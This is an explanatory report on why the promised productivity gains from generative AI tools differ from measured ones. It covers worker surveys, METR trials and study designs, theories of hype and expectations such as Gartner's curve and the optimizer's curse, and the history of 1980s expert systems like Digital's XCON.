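# Promised and measured value of AI in companies and research groups

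## What is promised, what is measured and where the two can part

Companies and research groups use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, to answer customers, draft reports, write programs and take notes in medical consultations. Some of these tools are chatbots, which reply to one request at a time, and others are agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with little human direction. Sellers promise saved time or higher output, and managers often buy on that promise, but the gains they can later measure are often smaller. In a US national survey in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* By the users' own estimates, the tools saved 2.2% of all working hours.

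Many practitioners (people who use, build or manage AI tools as part of a job) have lowered their expectations of the tools but are reluctant to give them up. When METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited programmers for an experiment in late 2025, a growing number declined because they did not want to work without AI. That reluctance can be consistent with a national saving of about 2%, because the two observations measure different things. When is practitioners' scepticism justified, and about what?

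### The expectation-realisation gap

The expectation-realisation gap is the benefit someone expected from an AI tool before using it minus the benefit measured afterwards, in the same units. The term comes from *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of trials in software engineering and medicine.

Microsoft advertised DAX Copilot, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, as saving five minutes per encounter. One study in Lobentanzer's review found that doctors using DAX spent about 46 seconds less per patient on documentation. Part of the difference may come from comparing two different quantities, because an encounter includes more than its paperwork. Lobentanzer proposes writing the expectation down as a number before deployment, archiving it, and measuring the same quantity later.

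Measured gains can also be larger than people estimate. Programmers who wrote a small web server with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished in 56% less time but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Lobentanzer's review reports this result and still concludes that expectations are systematically too high. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the review states no rule for which studies it includes and several of its cases concern systems from before 2025. The review does establish that large gaps between expected and measured value occur in quite different fields, but not how common they are.

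Promises also differ by who makes them. Vendors tend to make promises about tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own paper on the test reported a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times for its model GPT-5 once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures. Executives make promises about whole organisations, sometimes through an AI mandate, which is an instruction to use AI or to reach a set productivity target with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company whose management asked for productivity to double, and attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI.

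Users have expectations about their own work, and researchers have them about systems they have built and trials whose results they haven't yet seen. Before the results of one METR trial were known, economists predicted that AI would speed up programmers by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but it slowed them by 19%. The gap between expected and measured value also depends on whose expectation is used. A gain of 1.5 times is very large by the standards of workplace technology, but it would fall short for an executive who asked for two times and exceed the expectations of a developer who expected no gain.

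### From a benchmark score to national productivity

People can test a claim about AI at several levels, and a gain at one level may not lead to a gain at the next. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, a trade-press analysis, distinguishes between task, process, company and economy. The chain below has slightly more levels because much of the argument is about the first and last ones.

| Level | What people measure | Why the gain may shrink before the next level |
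|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of test tasks that an AI system completes | Real tasks are messier, and someone has to check the result |
| Task-level gain | Speed or quality on one task, with and without AI | The task fills only part of the job |
| A person's output | Finished work per week | The next step in the process may not keep pace |
| The firm's output | Products shipped, cases closed | Tools and training cost money, and extra output may not sell |
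| Profit | Revenue minus costs | One firm's gain may be a rival's loss |
| National productivity | Output per hour worked | (many other causes move this figure too) |

Researchers often summarise an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR (2026), which publishes such estimates, warns against concluding from a four-hour horizon, for example, that a manager can hand over every shorter task, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Failures may also become more complicated as systems improve, so that each one takes more human labour to sort out.

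How much a faster task speeds up a person's whole week depends mostly on how much of the week they spend on it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that they did the assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. It treats these figures as soft upper bounds on each person's overall gain. Someone who works four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings does 2.5 days' work in one day, not four.

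The dilution continues inside a firm. Suppose a tool saves 30% of the time on certain tasks, and those tasks fill 20% of a job. The user saves 6% of working time. If 40% of staff use the tool, the firm saves 2.4%. If half of that time goes to useful work, 1.2% remains:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.012

These figures are illustrative, but the early ones are not far from American averages. The survey behind the FRED Blog figures finds that workers use AI during 6.3% of all working hours and save time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. Without AI, the assisted work would have filled about 8.5%, so the tools cut its duration by roughly a quarter. If users work average hours, each saves between 5% and 6% of the week. These estimates are rough because, as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains, respondents choose from brackets that stop at "more than 4" additional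 hours, so savings of five and twenty hours are recorded the same way. The same series shows the national saving rising from 1.4% in late 2024.

The final factor, the half, is the least understood. It is a form of pass-through, the share of a task-level gain that reaches finished output, revenue or profit. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Recent users of generative AI had cut their working time by 3.8%, or 1.4% across all workers, but time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saving as leisure on the job. They may be right, but both quantities are workers' own guesses, and noise in guesses pulls a correlation towards zero even where a real link exists.

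In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that 85% of Danish chatbot users moved the time they saved to other job tasks. They also matched their survey to official records and ruled out average effects above 2% on earnings or recorded hours up to December 2024. Workers may have produced more without earning more, so the result is weaker evidence about output than about pay. The data also predate most use of coding agents.

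The arithmetic can also produce a large saving. If everyone on a software team uses agents for 60% of the job and saves half the time on that work, the team saves 30% of its time, and a pass-through of one half leaves 15%. It would be wrong to generalise from the average office to that team, or from the team to the office.

### Speed gain and value gain

So far, this section has treated the tasks as fixed. In practice, people change what they do once some tasks take less time, and then the speed gain (how much faster they work) differs from the value gain (how much more worthwhile work they do).

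METR (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review before they join a project). Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The speed gain can correctly be given as 33%, because the old day's work would now take six hours, or as 50%, because the new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI.

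The value gain lies between the speed gain on the old tasks and the speed gain on the new ones, and its size depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41%. The range widens as the time needed for a pull request falls further. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speed gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while value rises by 124% by the same formula.

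In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that, in general, the value gain from AI is at least as large as the speed gain on old tasks and no larger than the speed gain on new tasks. Their proof assumes that doubling every kind of output doubles total value, and that people divide their time to produce the most value. The second assumption requires people to know how much AI helps with each task. Where the gains people expect from AI differ from the gains they get, they may not know this, and the ordering can fail.

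The upper bound can be very loose. One of the two had begun using Claude Code to build personal apps that would once have taken months and now took minutes. He had rarely bothered to build such apps before, which suggests that their value was modest despite the enormous time saving. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks". They seem to be common in programming. In a small check of METR's session data, a staff member would not have done 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI.

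The same pattern appears when people judge their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working 3 times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. These are opinions from volunteers (about 2% of the people METR emailed replied), and value is harder to judge than speed. Still, the difference suggests that a promise of "three times faster" can be honest, and so can a manager's report of a smaller gain. Measurements can also understate the value of AI, because timing old tasks misses valuable work that nobody could attempt before.

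### Why measured gains fall short

Lobentanzer attributes the shortfalls to three causes. The first is friction with existing workflows, because staff use the tool for only some of their work or have to fit it into systems designed for something else. In a trial of AI note-taking tools at the University of California, Los Angeles, doctors used them in only about a third of visits. The second is the effort of checking output, which projections made before deployment rarely include. The third is a mismatch between the promised benefit and what the evaluation measures, as with the minutes per encounter. *Position* (2026) widens the first cause to include how an organisation is structured, how its people learn, and whether they have any incentive to use the tool well. Better models may reduce the effort of checking, but they do little to improve incentives and cannot correct a mismatched measure.

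When only time is measured, skipping the checks on an AI model's work counts as time saved. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask an AI model for a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes without checking it. Measured by time alone, the second analyst did better, despite passing two errors on to somebody else.

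Lijo compares such cases by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra defects that slip through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. A wrong colour on a slide will take far less than that, but a wrong figure in a board memo may take more. Two practitioners can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

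### How researchers measure a gain

A worker can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it. Every estimate of a gain from AI therefore relies on a comparison, and study designs differ in how they make it.

A randomised trial decides by chance which people get an AI tool, or which tasks it may be used for. This tends to even out skill, motivation and task difficulty between the groups, so a difference in results larger than luck would likely produce is evidence of the tool's effect. Analysts often keep everyone in their assigned group, even people who were given the tool and never opened it. The comparison then measures the effect of a firm handing out the tool, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it.

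Trials measure average effects better than effects in individual cases. Each programming task in METR's first trial was done only once, either with AI or without. Lijo calculates that, based on those data alone, AI may have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

When researchers can't randomise, they often use difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as arguably the most popular design for such cases. Suppose a support team gets an AI tool and goes from resolving 20 cases a day to 25, while a similar team without it goes from 20 to 22. Researchers using this method would attribute three of the five extra cases to the tool, assuming that without it both teams' output would have changed by the same amount.

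In a staggered rollout, people or firms adopt at different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a rollout among 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an early AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

These comparisons miss improvements that reach everyone at once, such as a better model released to all groups in the same month, because the difference between the groups stays the same. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, total output on the chosen measure rose by a factor of 2.09, while each developer's own adoption and use accounted for a factor of 1.5. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once in early 2026. It may be due to AI or to something else, and the data cannot show which.

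Selection effects can distort any of these designs, because the people who take part in a study, or the tasks they submit, may differ from the rest. Logs of AI sessions contain only the work that people thought worth giving to AI, which inflates the apparent gain. METR's late-2025 experiment probably understated what the tool can do. Besides the programmers who stayed away, 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

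## Theories of how expectations rise and fall

Comparing a company's expectation with its result at one date shows how large the gap is, but not where the expectation came from or how it will change. Market analysts, sociologists, information-systems researchers and decision theorists have proposed explanations, mostly before generative AI existed. Several can be true at once because they concern different things: press attention, funding, confidence, continued use and the arithmetic of choosing among options. (The productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms reorganise and rises later, describes output, not expectations.) Some of these theories are much easier to refute than others.

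### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn created the hype cycle in 1995 for a one-off research note while she was an analyst at Gartner, a firm that sells advice on technology purchases. The graph shows enthusiasm for a new technology rising steeply, falling steeply, then rising gently and levelling off. Pollock and Williams (2026) report in *After Hype* that Fenn drew on John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* for the names of the stages. The graph combines a bell curve for early excitement with an S-curve for the slower improvement in what the technology can do.

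Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the phases and give rough adoption levels for them. The technology trigger, which Gartner now calls the innovation trigger, is a breakthrough, demonstration or press release that attracts publicity, usually before there is anything to buy. Press coverage then grows until the peak of inflated expectations, when products exist but are expensive or hard to use, and most companies that look into the technology don't adopt it. In the trough of disillusionment, some early trials fail publicly, journalists lose interest, and weaker suppliers merge or close. The remaining suppliers keep improving their products. On the slope of enlightenment, companies learn where the technology is useful. Adoption is often still well below 5% of the potential market when this phase begins. On the plateau of productivity, about 30% of the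 intended users have adopted or are adopting it. The full cycle normally takes five to eight years, but Linden and Fenn say some technologies take as few as two and others as many as twenty.

They advise managers not to buy a technology just because it is fashionable or dismiss it just because it isn't, which is sensible whatever the merits of the curve. But the curve also implies that disappointment will come and recovery will follow.

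Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utility reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power from gasified coal), they compared Gartner's account with counts of news articles and search requests. Based on this comparison, they strongly criticised the method and suggested that Gartner base the curve on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, but Steinert worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

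Three technologies from one industry can't show how often the curve holds. The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many spread without a slump, and six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. On those figures, a manager who sticks with a technology in the trough because they expect it to recover will be wrong more often than right.

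It is hard to find a counterexample to Gartner's curve because the exceptions Linden and Fenn allow cover nearly every history a technology could have. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through the cycle repeatedly (in 2003 they listed AI as one), and "ghost" technologies linger in the trough until they become obsolete or turn up inside other products. Gartner's charts can't serve as evidence for the curve either, because analysts place each technology by consensus, and in the early phases they go by the amount of hype more than by maturity. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that they never move a technology backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, although Gartner did move two AI technologies backwards in 2024.

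Another problem is the vertical axis, which is visibility in Linden and Fenn's drawing but expectations in the version that Pollock and Williams reproduce. A technology can get less press while its users expect more from it, and neither visibility nor expectations measures benefit. Simulations give another reason for caution. In *Modeling Hype*, feedback between expectations, media attention and technical progress is enough to make expectations overshoot. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can generate the curve. If so, even news coverage that followed the curve exactly wouldn't show that a technology had become more useful.

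Generative AI fits the curve badly because attitudes toward it match the trough, while its use is high enough for the plateau. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places it in the trough. According to Gartner's *The Latest Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026), concern has moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves, which sounds like disillusionment. Yet 39.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work in a single week in 2026, and Linden and Fenn's plateau begins at about 30% adoption.

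Gartner could reply that its customers are companies, and that an employee using a chatbot does not count as a company deployment. Testing the theory would require deciding in advance which users it covers and asking the same companies every year how much they expect AI to save them. If their estimates rose steadily, or fell and stayed low, the curve would be wrong about generative AI.

### How promises turn into requirements

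Gartner's curve treats early enthusiasm mainly as an error that experience corrects. Sociologists of expectations study what the enthusiasm does in the meantime.

Van Lente (1993) argues in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. When an engineer or a firm announces that something will be possible, the announcement attracts money, staff and partners. Once sponsors have committed, they write the promised performance into plans and budgets, and the people who made the promise have to meet it. Competitors also come under pressure, since each fears that the others will deliver. One of Van Lente's cases is the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

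An AI mandate can likewise turn an expectation about AI into a target for developers, as happened at the software company whose management asked for productivity to double.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) sets out the field's shared view that expectations guide technical work, help to justify it and attract investment. Nerlich (2017) adds that portraying the future in a certain way prompts others to act now, for instance by investing, and that those actions help to bring that future about. An exaggerated promise can therefore raise the money that later makes it true. A gap between a promise and today's result doesn't prove that the promise was foolish, but a customer who has already paid for the result still doesn't have it.

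The people who benefit from a promise may not be the ones who have to keep it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as a way of legitimising ventures by exaggerating their benefits and playing down their limits, which helps some people and harms others. A founder may already have raised capital, and a sales team earned its commission, before a project manager has to produce the promised saving.

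Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that people draw on their memories of earlier promises when they make or judge a new one. They interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients, and compared old forecasts for the field with recent ones. Memories of earlier promises are unreliable, because people commonly revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened. A manager whose AI project has failed may sincerely remember expecting little from it. This is a good reason to write expectations down beforehand, as Lobentanzer proposes.

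The theory is weakest on causation. Bold promises and large budgets may go together because promising technologies attract both. Case histories do not easily separate the two explanations, since they tend to follow promises that received funding. The theory would be in doubt if, among projects with similar technical results, those with bolder promises raised no more money, or if firms generally set their AI targets from their own pilot results and ignored vendors' claims.

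### The certainty trough

Brown and Michael, citing the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, also suggest that expectations depend on how close a person is to the work. The best-known version of this idea is the certainty trough, from MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie plots doubt against distance from the place where people produce the knowledge. Doubt is high among those who build and test a technology. It drops, forming the trough, among those who are committed to the technology but know it second-hand, and is high again among those who oppose it or back an alternative.

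The makers of a guidance system know which tests went badly and how much judgement went into the published accuracy figure. Committed users receive the figure without most of these caveats.

| Position | In missile guidance | A rough equivalent for an AI tool | Predicted doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the knowledge | Engineers who build and test the system | Engineers who evaluate the tool | High |
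| Committed, at a distance | Officials whose plans rely on the missile | An executive who bought the tool | Low |
| Opposed, or backs a rival | Supporters of crewed bombers | A supplier of a competing product | High |

Practitioners are hard to place in this scheme. A programmer who works with a coding agent is a user of AI, and so might belong in the trough of the graph. But the programmer also finds out first-hand whether the agent's code works, which is closer to a missile tester's job than to a defence official's. Unless researchers decide where practitioners belong before they collect data, the theory can accommodate either answer.

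If the programmer is in a similar position to the missile testers, then practitioners' doubts rest on knowledge that their managers lack, and managers should take them seriously. The doubts could still be wrong. Supporters of crewed bombers also doubted the missiles, for reasons that had little to do with test data.

The forecasts for METR's first trial don't support the theory. Machine-learning experts were no more cautious than economists, although they knew the technology better. This is weak evidence, because an average forecast doesn't show how sure the forecasters were. A better test would ask builders, buyers and outsiders for a range that they are 90% sure will contain the gain from a particular tool. The theory predicts that buyers will give the narrowest range, so it fails for that tool if builders do.

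### Disappointment and continued use

Anol Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted research on why consumers buy a product again to explain what happens to a person's expectation after they start using a system. He tested the explanation on users of online banking.

In the expectation-confirmation model, a person forms an expectation of a system, uses it, and compares the experience with the expectation. If the system does at least as well as expected, which is called confirmation, the person becomes more satisfied with it and considers it more useful. If it does worse, both satisfaction and perceived usefulness fall. Together, these determine whether the person intends to keep using the system.

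Someone can therefore be disappointed with an AI tool and still refuse to give it up. A consultant who expected a tool to save ten hours a week and saves only three will be disappointed, but the three hours are still useful. A colleague who expected one hour and also saves three will be happier with the same result. If a survey asks whether AI has lived up to their expectations, the two will give opposite answers. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for the tool needs to know how many hours it saves.

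Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, found that among 124 employees of a state transport department, ratings of an AI assistant's usefulness fell during a pilot, while intention to use it barely changed. They interpret the fall with Bhattacherjee's model. But their questionnaire covered usefulness, ease of use, intention and trust but not satisfaction, so the pilot illustrates the model without really testing it.

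The model also assumes that people are free to stop using the tool. When AI use is mandatory, people may continue only because they were told to, so a company that counts active users will learn little about whether the tool met anyone's expectations.

To test the model properly, researchers would record people's expectations before they used the tool, then compare the satisfaction of people who got the same result from it. If those with high and low expectations were equally satisfied, Bhattacherjee would be wrong about what produces satisfaction. If satisfaction didn't help predict who keeps using the tool, after accounting for how useful each person found it, the model wouldn't need satisfaction as a step.

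### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse*, by James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), explains why disappointment can occur even when nobody exaggerates and every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimate will tend to pick an overestimated one, because overestimating a project makes it more likely to rank first.

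The proof is short. Write μ(i) for the true value of project i and V(i) for its estimate, and suppose that each estimate is right on average, so that E[V(i)] = μ(i), where E stands for the average over many repetitions. Let b be the project that is really best, and let c be the project that the manager chooses because its estimate is highest. Then V(c) is at least as large as V(b), or the manager would have chosen b. And μ(b) is at least as large as μ(c), because b is really best. Taking averages gives:

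E[V(c)] ≥ E[V(b)] = μ(b) ≥ E[μ(c)]

So the estimate for the chosen project is, on average, at least as high as the project's true value. It is higher on average if errors sometimes put another project ahead of b.

Suppose a firm considers ten AI projects, each of which would really save $100,000, or 100 for short. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them lie between 90 and 110. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning estimate therefore averages:

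100 + 1.54 × 10 = 115.4

The project delivers 100, about 15 less than the manager expected. Some disappointment is almost certain, because the highest estimate falls below 100 only if all ten do, which happens once in 1,024 times. No other choice would have been better, since all ten projects were equally good.

A firm that considers more projects should expect the winner to fall further short of its estimate. The average disappointment is 5.6 with two projects and 25 with a hundred. A wider search will still usually find a better project when the true values differ.

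Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before relying on it. Suppose that the true values of such projects are spread normally around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and that the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ. The best guess at a project's true value is then:

m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

In the example, the projects all have the same true value, so τ and w are both zero and every estimate shrinks to 100. The manager therefore expects 100, which is what the chosen project delivers. If the true values varied with a standard deviation of 10, w would be one half. The highest of ten estimates would then average about 122, because differences in true value would add to the spread caused by errors. Halving its distance from 100 gives 111, which is also what the chosen project would deliver on average.

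Shrinking can change which project ranks first when some estimates are less precise than others. With the same mean and spread of true values, an estimate of 130 whose error has a standard deviation of 20 shrinks to 106, while an estimate of 120 whose error has a standard deviation of 5 shrinks only to 116. A high forecast from an untried vendor may therefore deserve to rank below a modest forecast from a careful pilot.

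A manager rarely knows m and τ, but can estimate them from finished projects or, roughly, from the current estimates. If the current estimates vary about as much as their errors alone would cause, the projects probably don't differ much.

The example also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI projects. If all ten estimates rely on the same vendor's benchmark, they will tend to be wrong together, so picking the highest causes less disappointment. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the average disappointment halves to 7.7. If every vendor adds 20 to its estimate, however, the average is also 20 too high, and shrinking the estimates towards it removes none of the exaggeration. Shrinking them towards the results of finished projects would remove some of it.

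The inequality is a theorem, so no observation can refute it, but a firm could test whether selection explains its own disappointments. It would record an estimate for every proposal, then carry out the winner and a few projects drawn at random from the full list. If the estimates were unbiased, the random projects would match their estimates on average and the winner would tend to fall short. If the random projects fell short by as much as the winner, the estimates were already too high before the firm chose a project.

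## The expert systems of the 1980s as a historical test

It is too early to say where expectations of generative AI will settle, but an earlier wave of commercial AI has ended. In the 1980s, companies built and bought expert systems, programs that apply rules from human specialists to a narrow task, such as assessing loans or diagnosing equipment faults. Sellers promised a great deal, and companies stopped using many of the systems within a few years. Today's buyers can learn more from this history if the abandoned systems worked, because systems that didn't work are a poor guide to AI tools that do.

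### How an expert system worked

An early and famous expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American manufacturer, let customers choose the parts of its VAX machines. A typical order had about 90 components, and some lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program, R1, that added whatever an order was missing and drew diagrams showing technicians where each part should go. Digital called its working version XCON.

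McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives two of the program's rules in English. One of them, simplified, is:

> IF the current job is to assign devices to controllers, a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type have no devices, THEN assign the drive to both controllers and record that they form a pair and support one device each.

The program kept a list of facts about the order. It repeatedly found a rule whose conditions matched those facts and carried out the rule's action, which changed the facts. In a test on 50 orders, it applied an average of 1,056 rules per order.

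McDermott wrote the first rules after five or six days of instruction and repeated reading of two manuals, then spent four months showing the program's output to specialists. When a specialist found a mistake, McDermott either changed the rule or, if it wrongly treated two situations alike, split it into two. Corrections therefore tended to increase the number of rules.

The rules also depended on one another. On average, any of three rules could run immediately before a given rule, and any of three immediately after it. If Digital had brought out a controller that could serve a two-port drive on its own, the program could have taken account of it only after someone rewrote the rule above and checked every later rule that relied on finding a pair of controllers.

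### XCON at Digital

Before XCON, technical editors checked Digital's orders by hand. Polit (1984), a Digital employee, recounts in *R1 And Beyond* that the editors had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate their work had failed. So Digital had a costly problem that it knew conventional software had not solved.

In late 1979, six experts spent one to two hours on each of the 50 test orders and found 12 errors in XCON's knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, the program configured all 50 orders correctly. This shows that the errors were easy to repair, but the second run used the same orders, so it did not measure how often the program would be right on new ones. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95% to 98%.

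The same page says that people "reckoned" XCON was saving Digital $25 million a year, but doesn't say who made the estimate. *The Rise of Expert Systems, 1980*, a popular history, puts the savings at over $40 million a year and attributes that figure to Digital. Polit's account from inside Digital gives no figure for the savings.

The smaller figure is at least plausible. If XCON processed 80,000 orders in six or seven years, $25 million a year comes to about $2,000 per order, and probably less in later years, when there were more orders. That is not much for a machine that could cost well over $100,000. But Digital sold computers to AI researchers and wanted to enter the market for AI software, so it had a reason to publicise a high figure. By 1984 XCON configured every VAX-11 computer that Digital made in the United States, so there were no similar orders configured by hand to compare with.

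The costs are better documented. XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980, about 1,000 when the company's own staff took over its maintenance a year or so later, and 2,500 by 1984. The first maintainers were mostly engineers without expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott had written the program in. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, so it took about a year to train someone to maintain such a system. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

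The work of maintaining XCON kept growing. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite Digital's estimate that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year, and estimates that it had as many as 6,000 rules. If the rules changed at the same rate as the knowledge, staff had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year, or about ten every working day. Wright and colleagues worked for the telecommunications company AT&T and were promoting a different design, so they had some interest in stressing XCON's faults. However, they also admit that some of AT&T's own products changed almost as fast, so their design still needed frequent updates, although it made them easier.

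### Why companies dropped systems that worked

XCON was unusually successful, so it is weak evidence of how other expert systems performed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time a task took from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But people usually write about a system when it is new and they are proud of it, so these records probably favor early successes.

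*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up on commercial expert systems catalogued in 1987. Gill located an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill concluded that many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they failed to meet technical or economic objectives. Users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

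The one-third figure covers only expert systems that lasted long enough to be catalogued, so the survival rate across all projects was probably lower. Survival is also an imperfect measure of value, because a company can drop a system that has already repaid its cost or keep one that isn't worth having. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI projects, also asked practitioners for cases where their organisation carried on with a system that they thought it should have dropped. Finally, one third is hard to judge without knowing how much of the ordinary software from the same years was still in use in 1992.

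*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) reviews other follow-up studies, whose findings only partly match Gill's. One found that the main causes of failure were poor project control, too little money for maintenance and financial constraints, the last of which sounds economic. A study of 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont found no evidence that support from managers made a system more likely to succeed, but a comparison of three successes and three failures elsewhere found that it did. The evidence that expert systems failed because they lacked managers' support is therefore mixed.

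Nurminen and colleagues also describe eight systems they helped build at Nokia, the Finnish electronics company. Some had plain technical faults. A program for designing cables stayed in limited, mostly experimental use until 1996 because its rules could not produce enough kinds of cable, and engineers found its proposals clumsy to correct by hand. Another program was supposed to capture the design rules of experienced radio engineers. Its prototype was relatively easy to build, but the rules were harder to keep up to date. By contrast, Nokia used a third program to configure telephone exchanges for several hundred deliveries, and stopped using it when that line of business shrank.

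These cases make Gill's division between technical and managerial causes less clear. Losing a developer is a managerial problem, but it ends the system only if nobody else can maintain it, and that depends on the technology. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) notes that losing an expert may matter little when a field's knowledge is very stable. It mattered a lot at Digital, where up to half of the knowledge changed each year. The fairest reading of Gill's result is that most of the systems could do their jobs but needed more continuing work than their owners had planned.

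### How the market turned and what survived

Around 1982, XCON's success helped bring AI into the popular press, and many American companies took an interest in expert systems. People soon began using the term "AI" loosely. In the mid-1980s, INPUT, a market-research firm, quoted a software manager who predicted that sellers would soon claim AI for "anything that contains a slick algorithm".

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins followed up a 1984 British survey and found that the expert system projects in operation were relatively simple and that misconceptions about the technology were widespread among executives. In 1987, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal) still described its program as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to have gone into operation. This claim is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of systems in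 the published record, which suggests that even specialists had no reliable count.

Investors were the first to lose confidence. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but according to Gill it was an order of magnitude smaller, or roughly $400 million. Numerous vendors failed or reorganised. But Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, a trade newsletter from early 1990, reported that companies using expert systems had grown more confident over the same period. Its method was, by its own account, "less than scientific", since it relied on what vendors and selected users chose to disclose. Still, a vendor can go bankrupt while its customers are content, especially if it sold expensive specialised computers and the customers have found that a PC is good enough. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes how surviving vendors moved their tools to PCs.

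Some of the technology stayed in use under other names. People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine, which commentators call the AI effect. The boundary between expert systems and ordinary programs such as payroll was never sharp, and *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) discussed how hard it was to draw. By the late 1990s, companies could buy a "configurator" as a component of their general business software. Datamation's *Configuring success* describes it as an engine that a company loads with its product rules and that then checks whether an order includes all the necessary pieces and whether they work together. XCON had done the same job, but few buyers would have thought of the configurator as AI.

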